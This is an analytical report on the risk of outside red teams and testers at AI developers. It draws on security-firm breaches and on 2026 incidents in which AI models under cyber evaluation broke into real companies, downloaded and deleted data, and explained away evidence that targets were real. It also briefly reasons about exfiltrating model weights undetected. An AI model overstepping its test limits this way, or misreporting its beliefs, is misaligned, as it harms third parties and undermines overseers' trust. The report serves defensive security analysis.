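A thief can profit from hacking tools by selling them, as a case at Trenchant showed. Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, who became its general manager, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a broker that openly supplies the Russian government, according to the Department of Justice's press release *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (February 2026). Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that one item had an agreed price of $240,000 and another $2 million,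 with extra payments if Williams kept the tools working after a patch. He later noticed a South Korean broker reselling some of the same code, but kept selling. When the FBI warned Trenchant of a leak in 2024, the company had Williams oversee its inquiry, and it dismissed one of his subordinates. Some of Trenchant's work may have spread much further. Former employees told TechCrunch that the company had developed at least part of Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). During 2025 Google saw Coruna pass from a surveillance company's customer to suspected Russian spies and then to fake gambling and cryptocurrency websites, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*. Nobody has publicly proved that Williams sold it. FireEye's tools contained no zero-day exploits, so they would have fetched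 far less than Trenchant's, but brokers would want any unreported flaws that a private red team saved for later tests.

### Whether security firms are attacked more than others

The published accounts of these cases do not show how likely a security firm is to suffer a state attack in a given year, or whether the risk is higher than for other companies of the same size. The accounts come from companies that discovered an attack and chose, or had, to disclose it, so their number depends on how often attacks are detected and disclosed as well as how often they happen.

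| Company | Who noticed first | Customers known to be affected | Who blamed a state's hackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimecast | Microsoft | Fewer than 10 targeted | Mimecast linked it to the SolarWinds group, which governments later identified as the SVR |
| Malwarebytes | Microsoft | None | Malwarebytes |
| CrowdStrike | Microsoft | None | Two unnamed people, but not CrowdStrike |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | US agencies and others whose email it held | Microsoft |
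| BeyondTrust | BeyondTrust | A "limited" number, including the US Treasury | The US Treasury |
| SentinelOne | SentinelOne | None | SentinelOne |
| F5 | Not stated | A small percentage | F5 and CISA, without naming a country |

Security firms probably attract more attacks than companies of the same size in other industries, such as furniture manufacturing. SentinelOne points out that an intruder at a security firm may learn how thousands of organisations protect themselves. Criminals also buy and sell access to security products so that they can test malware against them, and some offer employees $20,000 or more for inside help. One ransomware group, Nitrogen, impersonates real businesses to buy genuine licences.

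There are also good reasons to expect security firms to disclose more. They employ people who can investigate an attack and write about it, and a well-told account can bring in business. SentinelOne published long reports about attacks that had failed, which few other companies would do. CrowdStrike disclosed the attempt on its email in the post announcing its free tool. But SentinelOne also says that talking about being a target is "practically taboo" for security vendors. Firms may be willing to describe attacks they stopped but reluctant to admit to those that succeeded, in which case the public record would make them look better defended than they are.

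Security firms' superior detection probably explains less of the record than it appears to. Mimecast, Malwarebytes and CrowdStrike all learned of the activity from Microsoft, which could see it because it ran the service under attack. Microsoft could have given the same warning to a bank or a law firm, which might never have told the public.

Comparing victims within a single campaign avoids some of these problems, though the results are rough. In the SolarWinds campaign, SVR operators worked manually inside the networks of about 100 organisations. At least four of the campaign's victims sold security products: FireEye, Mimecast, Malwarebytes and Microsoft. That would be about 4 percent, and the true share may be higher because most victims have not identified themselves. Security firms make up a much smaller share of the economy, so the SVR probably favoured them. But it also favoured technology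 companies in general, and nobody has published the share of comparable technology companies that it attacked.

The ShadowPad intrusions do not support the same conclusion about China. SentinelOne said the 70 or more victims were in sectors including manufacturing, government, finance, telecommunications and research. It did not mention security firms, but its list was incomplete.

Existing lists of incidents are also not much help in counting state attacks on security firms. The Council on Foreign Relations files the Malwarebytes intrusion under "private sector", a category that does not separate security firms from other companies. A better list would still need consistent rules about what to count. SentinelOne's case could count as two state attacks or none, depending on whether probing and an intrusion at a supplier qualify. Code thefts, such as those from CrowdSec and 1Password in 2026,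 should count only if there is evidence that a state was responsible, since criminals steal code too.

All seven companies in the table are also well known and sell products to many customers. None is a small firm that only tests other organisations' defences. A foreign intelligence service would be less likely to notice such a firm and could reach fewer customers through it, but the firm would probably also have fewer people watching its own network. If a spy read its reports for a year, there might be no outside company such as Microsoft to alert it, and no public record of the breach to include in a table like this one.

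## Outside testers and contractors in AI developers' incidents of 2026

AI developers give outside companies access to their models and systems for many purposes besides red teaming. Three incidents in 2026 at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, involved such outsiders. In April, unauthorised users used a contractor's access to help them reach a restricted model. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real organisations during tests run with an outside firm. In October, a start-up said it had found a way into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own reports, and other developers had similar trouble that year, so the incidents don't show that Anthropic is less secure than its competitors.

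### The strangers who used Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic shared it only with a small group of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. A few people in a private channel on the chat service Discord got access anyway on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

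The group got in by combining a contractor's access with information leaked from a second supplier. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The contracting firm reportedly evaluated Anthropic's models, so the worker had a legitimate reason to access some of them. But the group also needed the new model's web address. Other hackers had broken into Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI developers with training data, and information about Anthropic's past practices had leaked. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that the group knew how Anthropic formatted its web addresses, which helped it guess the right one.

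Neither supplier's lapse would have looked very serious by itself. The leaked information revealed a naming pattern, not a password, and anyone assessing the damage at Mercor could easily have ranked it among the least serious losses. The contractor's access was presumably meant for other models, and no public account explains why it also worked on Mythos Preview. Guessing an address should not be enough to use a restricted model, so some check was probably missing or too permissive. RSA's thieves also had to combine what they stole with information from elsewhere.

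Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The wording suggests that the company may have learned of the access from journalists. According to SC Media, a spokesperson said the breach had affected no Anthropic systems and had stayed within the vendor's environment. The Next Web reported more cautiously that Anthropic had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

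Even if the stronger statement is correct, it leaves out the main loss, which is that the group could use Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of what people might do with it. The group could do so without accessing anything else. It did not need the model weights, and nobody has reported that it obtained them. This matters because a developer can cut off access to a model on its own computers but cannot recall a copy of the weights.

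The group had been using the model regularly since its launch and still had access when Fortune published its story on 23 April. It had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. At about the same time, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost its access, or whether it had used the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation, so the account of how the group found the model still depends mostly on press reports.

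The contractor reportedly evaluated models rather than attacking Anthropic's network, and a worker at the firm seems to have shared access with friends or acquaintances, so this was not a theft from a red team. But a testing firm's employees also have access that a client has restricted to them, and the client usually cannot see how they use it. A foreign intelligence service could bribe such an employee or break into their computer, and would be much less likely than a chat group to let a journalist find out.

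### Tests that reached real companies

Irregular is a security firm that AI developers hire to test their models before release. Among other things, it measures how well a model can carry out a cyberattack, which helps the developer choose safeguards. Irregular was therefore testing how well Anthropic's models could attack a network, whereas a red team would have tested the defenses of Anthropic's own network.

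The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but some of the machines were connected, and the models attacked real systems. The models were running without the safeguards that normally block hacking because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities.

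Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. ComplexDiscovery points out that OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while Anthropic's used a connection that was already open.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found that six had led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July, although at first it could reach only two of the three, neither of which had noticed anything.

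In four of the six runs, the model attacked the same company, whose domain happened to match the name of a fictional target. The model obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a different model published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran. One of these belonged to a security company that automatically scans new software for malware, and the model used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, a model that could not reach its intended target broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

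#### Who was responsible

Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It said that neither company had known the machines were online, and that both could have checked the connections and read the records more carefully. Anthropic also said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", without admitting that it was solely at fault.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the same events. It says that internet access was available unintentionally and that the choice of a fictional name matching a real domain was a "human oversight". Irregular's staff normally check for such matches, but they missed this little-known domain. CyberScoop's headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, applies the phrase to the incidents as a whole. Irregular used it only about the name, and a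 unique name would not have disconnected the machines from the internet. Neither company's account makes clear which of them was supposed to confirm that the machines were isolated.

The companies also emphasised different parts of the instructions. Irregular said the models had been given the simulated target's internal addresses and had attacked the real domain without being told to. Anthropic said the instructions did not state which systems were off limits. Both accounts can be true. A human tester would probably have asked before attacking a company on the open internet, but a red-team agreement states the limits anyway, so that nobody has to rely on the tester's judgement.

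Irregular said the clash of names had affected a few of its customers. CyberScoop reported that the models involved included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Anthropic's models. Competing developers had used the same test from Irregular, so the firm's mistake affected more than one of them. Irregular said it had no evidence that anyone had breached its customers' systems or leaked their data.

#### Why nobody noticed for months

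The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it. A fourth, from January, came to light in August while staff were assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and occurred during another evaluation built by Irregular. Anthropic's July search had missed it, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

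Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents but no others as serious. The company also revised some of its July account, which had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. After further analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. It also disclosed that the model in the four runs against one company had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. FireEye's and Microsoft's early accounts of their own breaches had also turned out to be incomplete.

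Although the models did not try to hide what they were doing and the evaluations recorded each step, neither the developer nor the testing firm noticed the January break-in for about seven months. SUNBURST, which the SVR had taken great care to hide, went undetected for only slightly longer.

Irregular says such behaviour is hard to spot among thousands of legitimate simulated attacks. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model does in these tests as suspicious. Irregular also usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations. The same problem could help a spy inside a testing firm, because an alarm about an attack means much less at a company whose employees and machines carry out attacks all day.

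Anthropic spent much of the spring improving its own defences. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. But it acknowledged that this work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and resumed them after asking testers to commit to stricter rules for isolating and monitoring the models.

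The company said its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents and that the evaluations ran on separate infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. If so, an intruder at Irregular could not have used the test machines to reach the weights. But the intruder might have been able to use unreleased models without their normal safeguards, and a foreign intelligence service would probably value that access more than modified public hacking tools like FireEye's.

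METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to confidential information from employees. It does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, so the two companies involved remain the main sources on what went wrong between them.

The incidents show that a developer with a large security programme did not know how an important supplier had configured its machines. A developer that hires a red team could be equally mistaken about where the team stores its findings. The incidents provide no direct evidence about thefts from testing firms, because nobody stole anything from Irregular.

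### Cathedral's route through office software

The October case came closer to a red-team exercise, although Anthropic had not hired Cathedral, the start-up that carried it out. Cathedral sells AI security tools and was founded by former members of the now-defunct US Department of Government Efficiency. It was taking part in Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report flaws. The Washington Post reviewed a draft report in which Cathedral described its work.

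*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that its AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction, took less than 12 hours to find paths to sensitive information. The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies. Anthropic added that the researchers had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12-hour figure is therefore a fair measure of how quickly the agents found a route through suppliers' products, but it understates the length of the whole attempt.

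凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports that the researchers reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic said the access covered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts at some customers and partners and basic user account records. It said the researchers had not reached customers' messages to Claude, Claude's replies, the code for its AI systems or the model weights.

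Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. It then stopped using the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix. It found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws, and it informed federal officials.

This result is better than in the July case, but only modest evidence that Anthropic would catch a foreign intelligence service. The monitoring detected some of what Cathedral did, but nobody has said how much it had already done by then. Cathedral also had little reason to move as slowly as the SVR did at FireEye.

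#### The dispute over rules and importance

Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, partly by not disclosing everything it had done in the company's systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

The version of Anthropic's rules published in May 2026 allowed researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove it existed. They were not to read communications or other data unless they came across it by accident, in which case they had to report it, and they were not to keep any data. If these rules still applied in October, reading salary details and internal messages seems inconsistent with them, unless the researchers opened very little and did so unintentionally. The public accounts do not give the number of records they opened, so outsiders cannot tell whether they complied.

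The rules also asked researchers not to tell anyone else about a flaw until Anthropic gave written permission. Cathedral kept the names of the software suppliers secret, but its draft report reached a newspaper and circulated inside the US government. It is not clear how the draft reached them or whether Anthropic had agreed to any of the disclosures.

The companies also disagreed about how important the findings were. Cathedral wrote that flaws in ordinary business software could compromise the infrastructure of even the most advanced organisations, and called this "a wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. An unnamed senior Trump administration official sided more with Cathedral, expressing shock at how quickly the intrusion had happened and concern that foreign competitors might not be far behind.

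Each side had a stake in the dispute. Cathedral sells security tools to companies and the government, and three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with it, according to the same official. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic had reason to play down the intrusion.

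Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read the report at The Washington Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside applications connected to a company's systems create a risk almost everywhere and are difficult to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better. His assessment seems about right, since Cathedral showed a serious weakness but did not show that it gave access to Anthropic's most valuable assets.

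#### What a hired red team could do that Cathedral could not

Under the bug-bounty rules, researchers could not send phishing emails to staff or enter buildings, and flaws that depended on an insider did not qualify for a reward. Real attackers use all of these methods, and a client can allow a red team to use them too, as CISA's client did with phishing. If Cathedral kept to the rules, it got into Anthropic's business systems with fewer options than a hired red team would have had. A hired team might therefore learn much more, which would make its records more sensitive.

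The rewards also gave researchers little reason to look at suppliers. Under the May rules, a flaw that another company had to fix, with Anthropic coordinating the repair, could earn $100 at Anthropic's discretion. Cathedral presumably had other motives, as people familiar with the matter said it wanted to draw attention to the security problems of leading AI developers. A developer could instead tell a red team at the outset to treat suppliers' software as a route to the weights.

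Of the documents known to have circulated outside an AI developer and its tester, Cathedral's draft is probably the closest to red-team findings about the developer. It described routes that had worked and what they led to. Anthropic had little control over who read it, because its main leverage over researchers was a promise not to sue those who followed the rules. The harm was probably small, since Anthropic had already closed the routes.

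### No known state theft from a developer's red team

These incidents differ from the FireEye theft. The strangers who used Mythos Preview had help from someone with legitimate access, the July break-ins resulted from a mistake in a test, and Cathedral reported its own intrusion. No public evidence connects any of the three to a foreign government.

Reports on Cathedral also mentioned other recent cases at AI developers, none of which involved a hired red team either. Yildirim describes an "ethical hack" of OpenAI that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. The strongest suspicion of state involvement concerns an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room. The FBI was exploring whether the engineer had meant to offer information to the Saudi government. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

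Coverage of these incidents includes no example of a state stealing findings, tools or access from a red team hired by an AI developer. This is only slightly reassuring, because developers seldom name the firms that try to break into their networks, and a breach at one of those firms might be reported without mentioning an AI developer. The firm might also disclose the breach only to its client.

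## What a stolen red-team file on an AI developer would be worth

At least one leading AI developer has hired a private firm to attack its own systems. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that SpecterOps, an American firm specialising in simulated attacks, was continuously testing the company's corporate and cloud environments and the production systems that run its products for customers. A firm with that job would learn a great deal about how to break into OpenAI.

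### How much access outside testers get

OpenAI named the environments that SpecterOps attacks but did not say whether the testers start from outside or with accounts that OpenAI supplies, whether any access stays open between tests, whether they may try to reach the model weights, or what records SpecterOps keeps. OpenAI has good reason to withhold these details because they would help a thief, but without them outsiders cannot judge how much a breach of SpecterOps would expose. Continuous testing probably produces a more current file than the tests that the European banks undergo every three years, and it may require more lasting access.

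SpecterOps also works with OpenAI to develop training material to improve the security skills of OpenAI's models. In April 2026 OpenAI included the firm in a programme that gives vetted defenders access to models with advanced hacking abilities. SpecterOps (2026) attributed this partly to its experience with red teams and defenders at large organisations, "including OpenAI itself". The firm later helped the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, build a simulated network on which the institute measured OpenAI's models. One testing firm can therefore hold several kinds of sensitive material connected with the same developer.

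Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls that protect its model weights. For example, a second employee has to approve each access request, and the network limits how fast data can leave sensitive areas. The report's section on weight security names no outside red team, though Anthropic may well use one.

Anthropic designed these protections to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as insiders with lasting access to systems that handle the weights, and said that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it had made. The exclusion still applied in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the company's next report. Anthropic added that no other leading developer could stop these attackers either.

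The nearest known equivalent to a red-team file on an AI developer may be the notes on Anthropic's flaws made by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security systems for Anthropic's own AI agents. METR reported publicly that the tester found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August, which suggests that others were still open about five months after the test.

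### RAND's security levels

The most widely used scale for judging such defences comes from RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer at each level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
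| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Anthropic does not use this scale, but its stated aim is roughly SL3, or slightly below because that aim excludes some insiders. The SVR's campaign against SolarWinds' customers would belong at SL4 or SL5.

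According to Irregular's summary, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. A stolen red-team file would make those estimates unreliable for the developer it described, because an elite team might need many months to find an unguarded route, but following a written account of it takes much less skill. A developer at security level 4 (SL4) might then be vulnerable to an ordinary state operation that it would otherwise have stopped.

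In a newsletter about the report, RAND nevertheless advised AI developers to hold red-team exercises run by third parties and to reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights. These recommendations are in tension, because an outside team adds people who may know how to reach the weights without authorisation. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the report, heads Irregular, which sells testing to AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in the first recommendation. But outside testing is also standard advice in other industries, including from regulators with no commercial interest in it.

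A later RAND report applies five similar levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that let a developer build better models. A developer can keep its weights in a few well-guarded places, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A red team looking for a route to the weights would probably go through many of these sources, and could copy valuable research into its notes even if it never accessed the weights.

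### The four assets at an AI developer

#### Tools

Red-team tools would probably be the least valuable part of the stolen file. Much of FireEye's collection was already public, and attackers have more public tools to choose from now. For example, FireEye had modified SharpHound, which collects data for BloodHound, a free program created by SpecterOps that maps routes through a network.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks that used AI-driven frameworks originally designed for red teaming. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's judgement that the tools these agents use "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker. A foreign intelligence service would gain even less from another set of such tools.

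The exception is a tester's account with access to AI models that lack the usual safeguards. It could be worth more to a thief than all the testers' scripts, because it works like a powerful hacking tool while it stays open. The developer could close it once somebody noticed the theft.

#### Findings

A developer's redactions give some idea of what findings are worth. According to rud.is, Anthropic published its list of ten controls in August but withheld caveats on six of them. It also acknowledged simple ways to disable some of the monitoring of its AI agents, but described them only in an unredacted version. Anthropic evidently thinks that letting attackers read about its controls does little harm as long as they don't learn where the controls fail. A good red-team report would describe those failures and the order in which to exploit them.

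Red-team findings at an AI developer may go out of date faster than at a bank, because the developer changes its systems more often. Between April and early summer 2026, Anthropic retired old infrastructure, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating. A map of its network from March would have been unreliable by August. But rapid growth also creates new weaknesses, and a team that tests continuously will record them soon after they appear.

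#### Standing access

A tester's standing access to the developer's systems could be worth even more than the tester's findings. The attackers who got into the US Treasury through BeyondTrust needed only a stolen key. Some of Anthropic's controls should make this harder. For example, privileged users have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved locations. A password stolen from a tester might therefore be useless on the thief's own computer. The password would be more dangerous if the thief had taken over a machine that Anthropic had approved for the tester.

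A breach in April 2026 shows that intruders can gain access to a model without obtaining its weights. According to rud.is' account of the August report, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key that worked on several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks, although Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. This is probably the incident that journalists reported at the time, and if so, the account adds detail about how the intruders got in.

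#### Knowledge of what defenders can detect

Anyone stealing model weights has to copy a very large file out of the developer's network without being detected. Anthropic describes its weights as multi-terabyte files. Copying two terabytes would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, and more than 18 days at 10. These speeds are only illustrations, since Anthropic has not published its limits. The thief would want to know how much data can leave before somebody investigates, and a red team that had tested this would have recorded the answer.

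### Why FireEye is an imperfect precedent

The FireEye breach shows that a foreign intelligence service will break into a testing firm and look for information about its clients. But nobody has shown that the SVR took test findings or standing access, so the mild public consequences of that theft are weak evidence of what would follow a theft from an AI developer's red team.

F5's loss of information about unrepaired flaws is a closer match for red-team findings, and BeyondTrust is a closer match for access. Neither closely matches what an attacker could ultimately take from an AI developer, which is the model weights. If a bank's red-team file leaks, the bank can change passwords, rebuild systems and often reverse fraudulent payments. An AI developer can also change passwords and rebuild systems, but it cannot take back copied weights.

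### Who should do the testing

#### The case against a private team

A private testing firm gives thieves a second place to steal the developer's secrets, and a rational thief would choose whichever is easier to break into. That will usually be the testing firm. Anthropic could move about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and few testing firms employ that many people in total.

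METR's experience supports this argument. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that year. In March a researcher put an application on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the application silently turned off the login requirement. Somebody found the server, took a key to publicly available models and used it for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but METR was not paying for it, so it received no bill that might have alerted it. Its staff were also used to enormous workloads and strange error messages.

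The attack in May was more worrying. Somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to access the most advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to look for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query its unpublished evaluation data, which wrongly included some material from non-public models. The hackers probed this service but do not seem to have found the flaw, which an independent researcher discovered and reported.

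METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, and called both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a security lead. A commercial red team should know more about defending a network than METR, a research organisation, but FireEye, Bit9 and F5 all had expertise and still lost secrets. The May attackers were apparently criminals. A foreign intelligence service would have been more patient and might have attacked without anyone warning METR.

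#### The case for testing anyway

A flaw exists whether or not anybody writes it down. If the developer doesn't look for it, the first person to find it may be a thief. Cathedral and METR's tester both found weaknesses in Anthropic's systems within weeks, and a state agency could spend years looking. On this view, the risk that a report could be stolen is a poor reason to refuse a test.

This is a strong argument for testing, but it supports private testers only if they find flaws that others would miss. It also rests on the assumption that an attacker either knows a flaw or doesn't. A red-team report shows how to combine many small flaws into a route that works, and which attempts the defenders noticed. An attacker who found each flaw separately might still take much longer to combine them, or get caught trying.

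#### Government testers

Government testers can offer things that a private firm cannot. Their staff may have security clearances and classified networks, and they can draw on intelligence about how foreign services operate. They can also deliver bad news more freely because they don't need to win the next contract. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* praises the two governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, had access to Anthropic's systems at several stages of model development.

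According to OpenAI, CAISI also looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Both collaborations concerned models and products, so they do not show that either government has acted as a red team and tried to steal weights from a developer's network.

A government's copy of the file could also be stolen, as the NSA's own tools were. The NSA had more resources than any private tester and still could not work out how it had lost the tools. The theft doesn't show that governments are worse than private firms at keeping secrets, since the NSA is also a much bigger target.

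Government testers make operational mistakes too. In late July 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with AI agents that it had deliberately given internet access. In ten runs, the agents took unauthorised action against real targets. In the worst case, one tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. In October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. In an earlier experiment, an AI agent inside one of AISI's isolated test environments identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its research timeline, despite initial countermeasures. Nobody stole anything in these cases, but a developer would have reason to question AISI closely before giving it a map of the developer's network.

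A developer might also worry that a government would keep a useful flaw for its own spying instead of helping to fix it, as the NSA did with a flaw in Windows. A civilian institute has less reason to do this, but it may have to share information with agencies that have more.

#### In-house testers

An in-house team avoids creating an outside copy of the red-team file, and it can test far more of the company. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an emergency effort in which more than 250 people examined over 100 service areas. OpenAI wants to make this a permanent cycle in which AI helps find and repair flaws and somebody independently retests the fixes. An outside team of ten could not test as much, and would spend its first weeks learning what employees already know.

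The main drawback of using employees as testers is that they are less independent. They may share their colleagues' blind spots or hesitate to embarrass a manager who decides their pay. The problem is worse if the employee is also the threat, as when Trenchant asked Peter Williams to oversee its inquiry into leaks he had caused.

In-house testing has the advantage of removing the outside firm, probably the weaker target, but the developer still has its own copy of the findings. The intruders who breached Microsoft searched its email for what staff knew about them, and a spy inside an AI developer could search for red-team reports in the same way. An insider who reads those reports may already have part of the access needed to use them.

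### A break-even example

The following example, in which every number is invented, shows how these risks offset each other. Suppose an AI developer has a 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. Hiring a private red team and fixing what it finds lowers that chance by 3 percentage points, to 7 percent. But if a capable thief breaks into the testing firm and takes the file, the chance rises by 20 points, to 27 percent.

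The expected loss from the file is the chance of such a breach multiplied by those 20 points. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is 1 point, and testing still leaves the developer 2 points better off.

| Yearly chance of a breach at the testers | Chance of weight theft with testing | Net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 3 points |
| 5% | 8% | 2 points |
| 10% | 9% | 1 point |
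| 15% | 10% | None |
| 25% | 12% | A loss of 2 points |

Testing is worthwhile if the chance of a breach is below the break-even point. That point is the benefit of testing divided by the harm from a breach, or 3 / 20 = 15 percent. It changes a lot with the assumptions, falling to 7.5 percent if a stolen file added 40 points and rising to 30 percent if it added only 10.

We can use the same calculation to compare testers. An in-house team that reduced the chance of theft to 8 percent, with no added risk from its own records, would do exactly as well as the private team with a 5 percent chance of a breach. The private team would have found more flaws, but the risk of its file being stolen would cancel that advantage.

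Nobody can yet measure any of the four inputs well:

- **The chance of weight theft without testing.** No public record covers both successful and failed attempts, and a careful thief would leave the developer unaware that anything had happened.
- **The reduction from testing.** A developer can count the flaws that it fixes, but it cannot tell which of them an attacker would have used.
- **The chance of a breach at the testers.** The public record includes hardly any small firms that only do testing.
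- **The harm from a stolen file.** There is no public case in which a state stole red-team findings about an AI developer and then used them.

A developer can at least narrow down the last of these by counting how many serious findings remain open and for how long. If it fixes most of them within a month, the file will be dangerous only for a short time. If half are still open after a year, 20 points might be too low.

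The example also simplifies who the thief is. A criminal who broke into the testing firm might take a model account and never open the report, while a state agency that wanted the weights would know how to use it. The example should therefore use the chance of a breach by someone able and willing to use the file, which is lower than the chance of any breach. But it understates the loss, because it counts only the weights and leaves out research secrets, customers' data and the harm to the testing firm's other clients.

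Without better data, the case for hiring outside testers looks reasonable but not overwhelming. The chance that a capable state breaches the testing firm in a given year seems to be below the 15 percent threshold, even if the firm attracts spies. But modest errors in two of the inputs would reverse the conclusion.

### How cheap AI-driven attacks change the sum

In December 2026 AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that AI models could break into a simulated company without human help, even though its network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In April the best model had only just managed to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

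*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months preparing the Zero Energy test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior before in its simulated networks.

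A stolen red-team file saves a thief less work if a model can find its own way through a network for $168. CISA's human red team took about two weeks to get from its first entry to a machine that managed its client's logins. That was a real network with a different design, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough to matter. In the example, this might reduce the harm from a stolen file from 20 points to 10.

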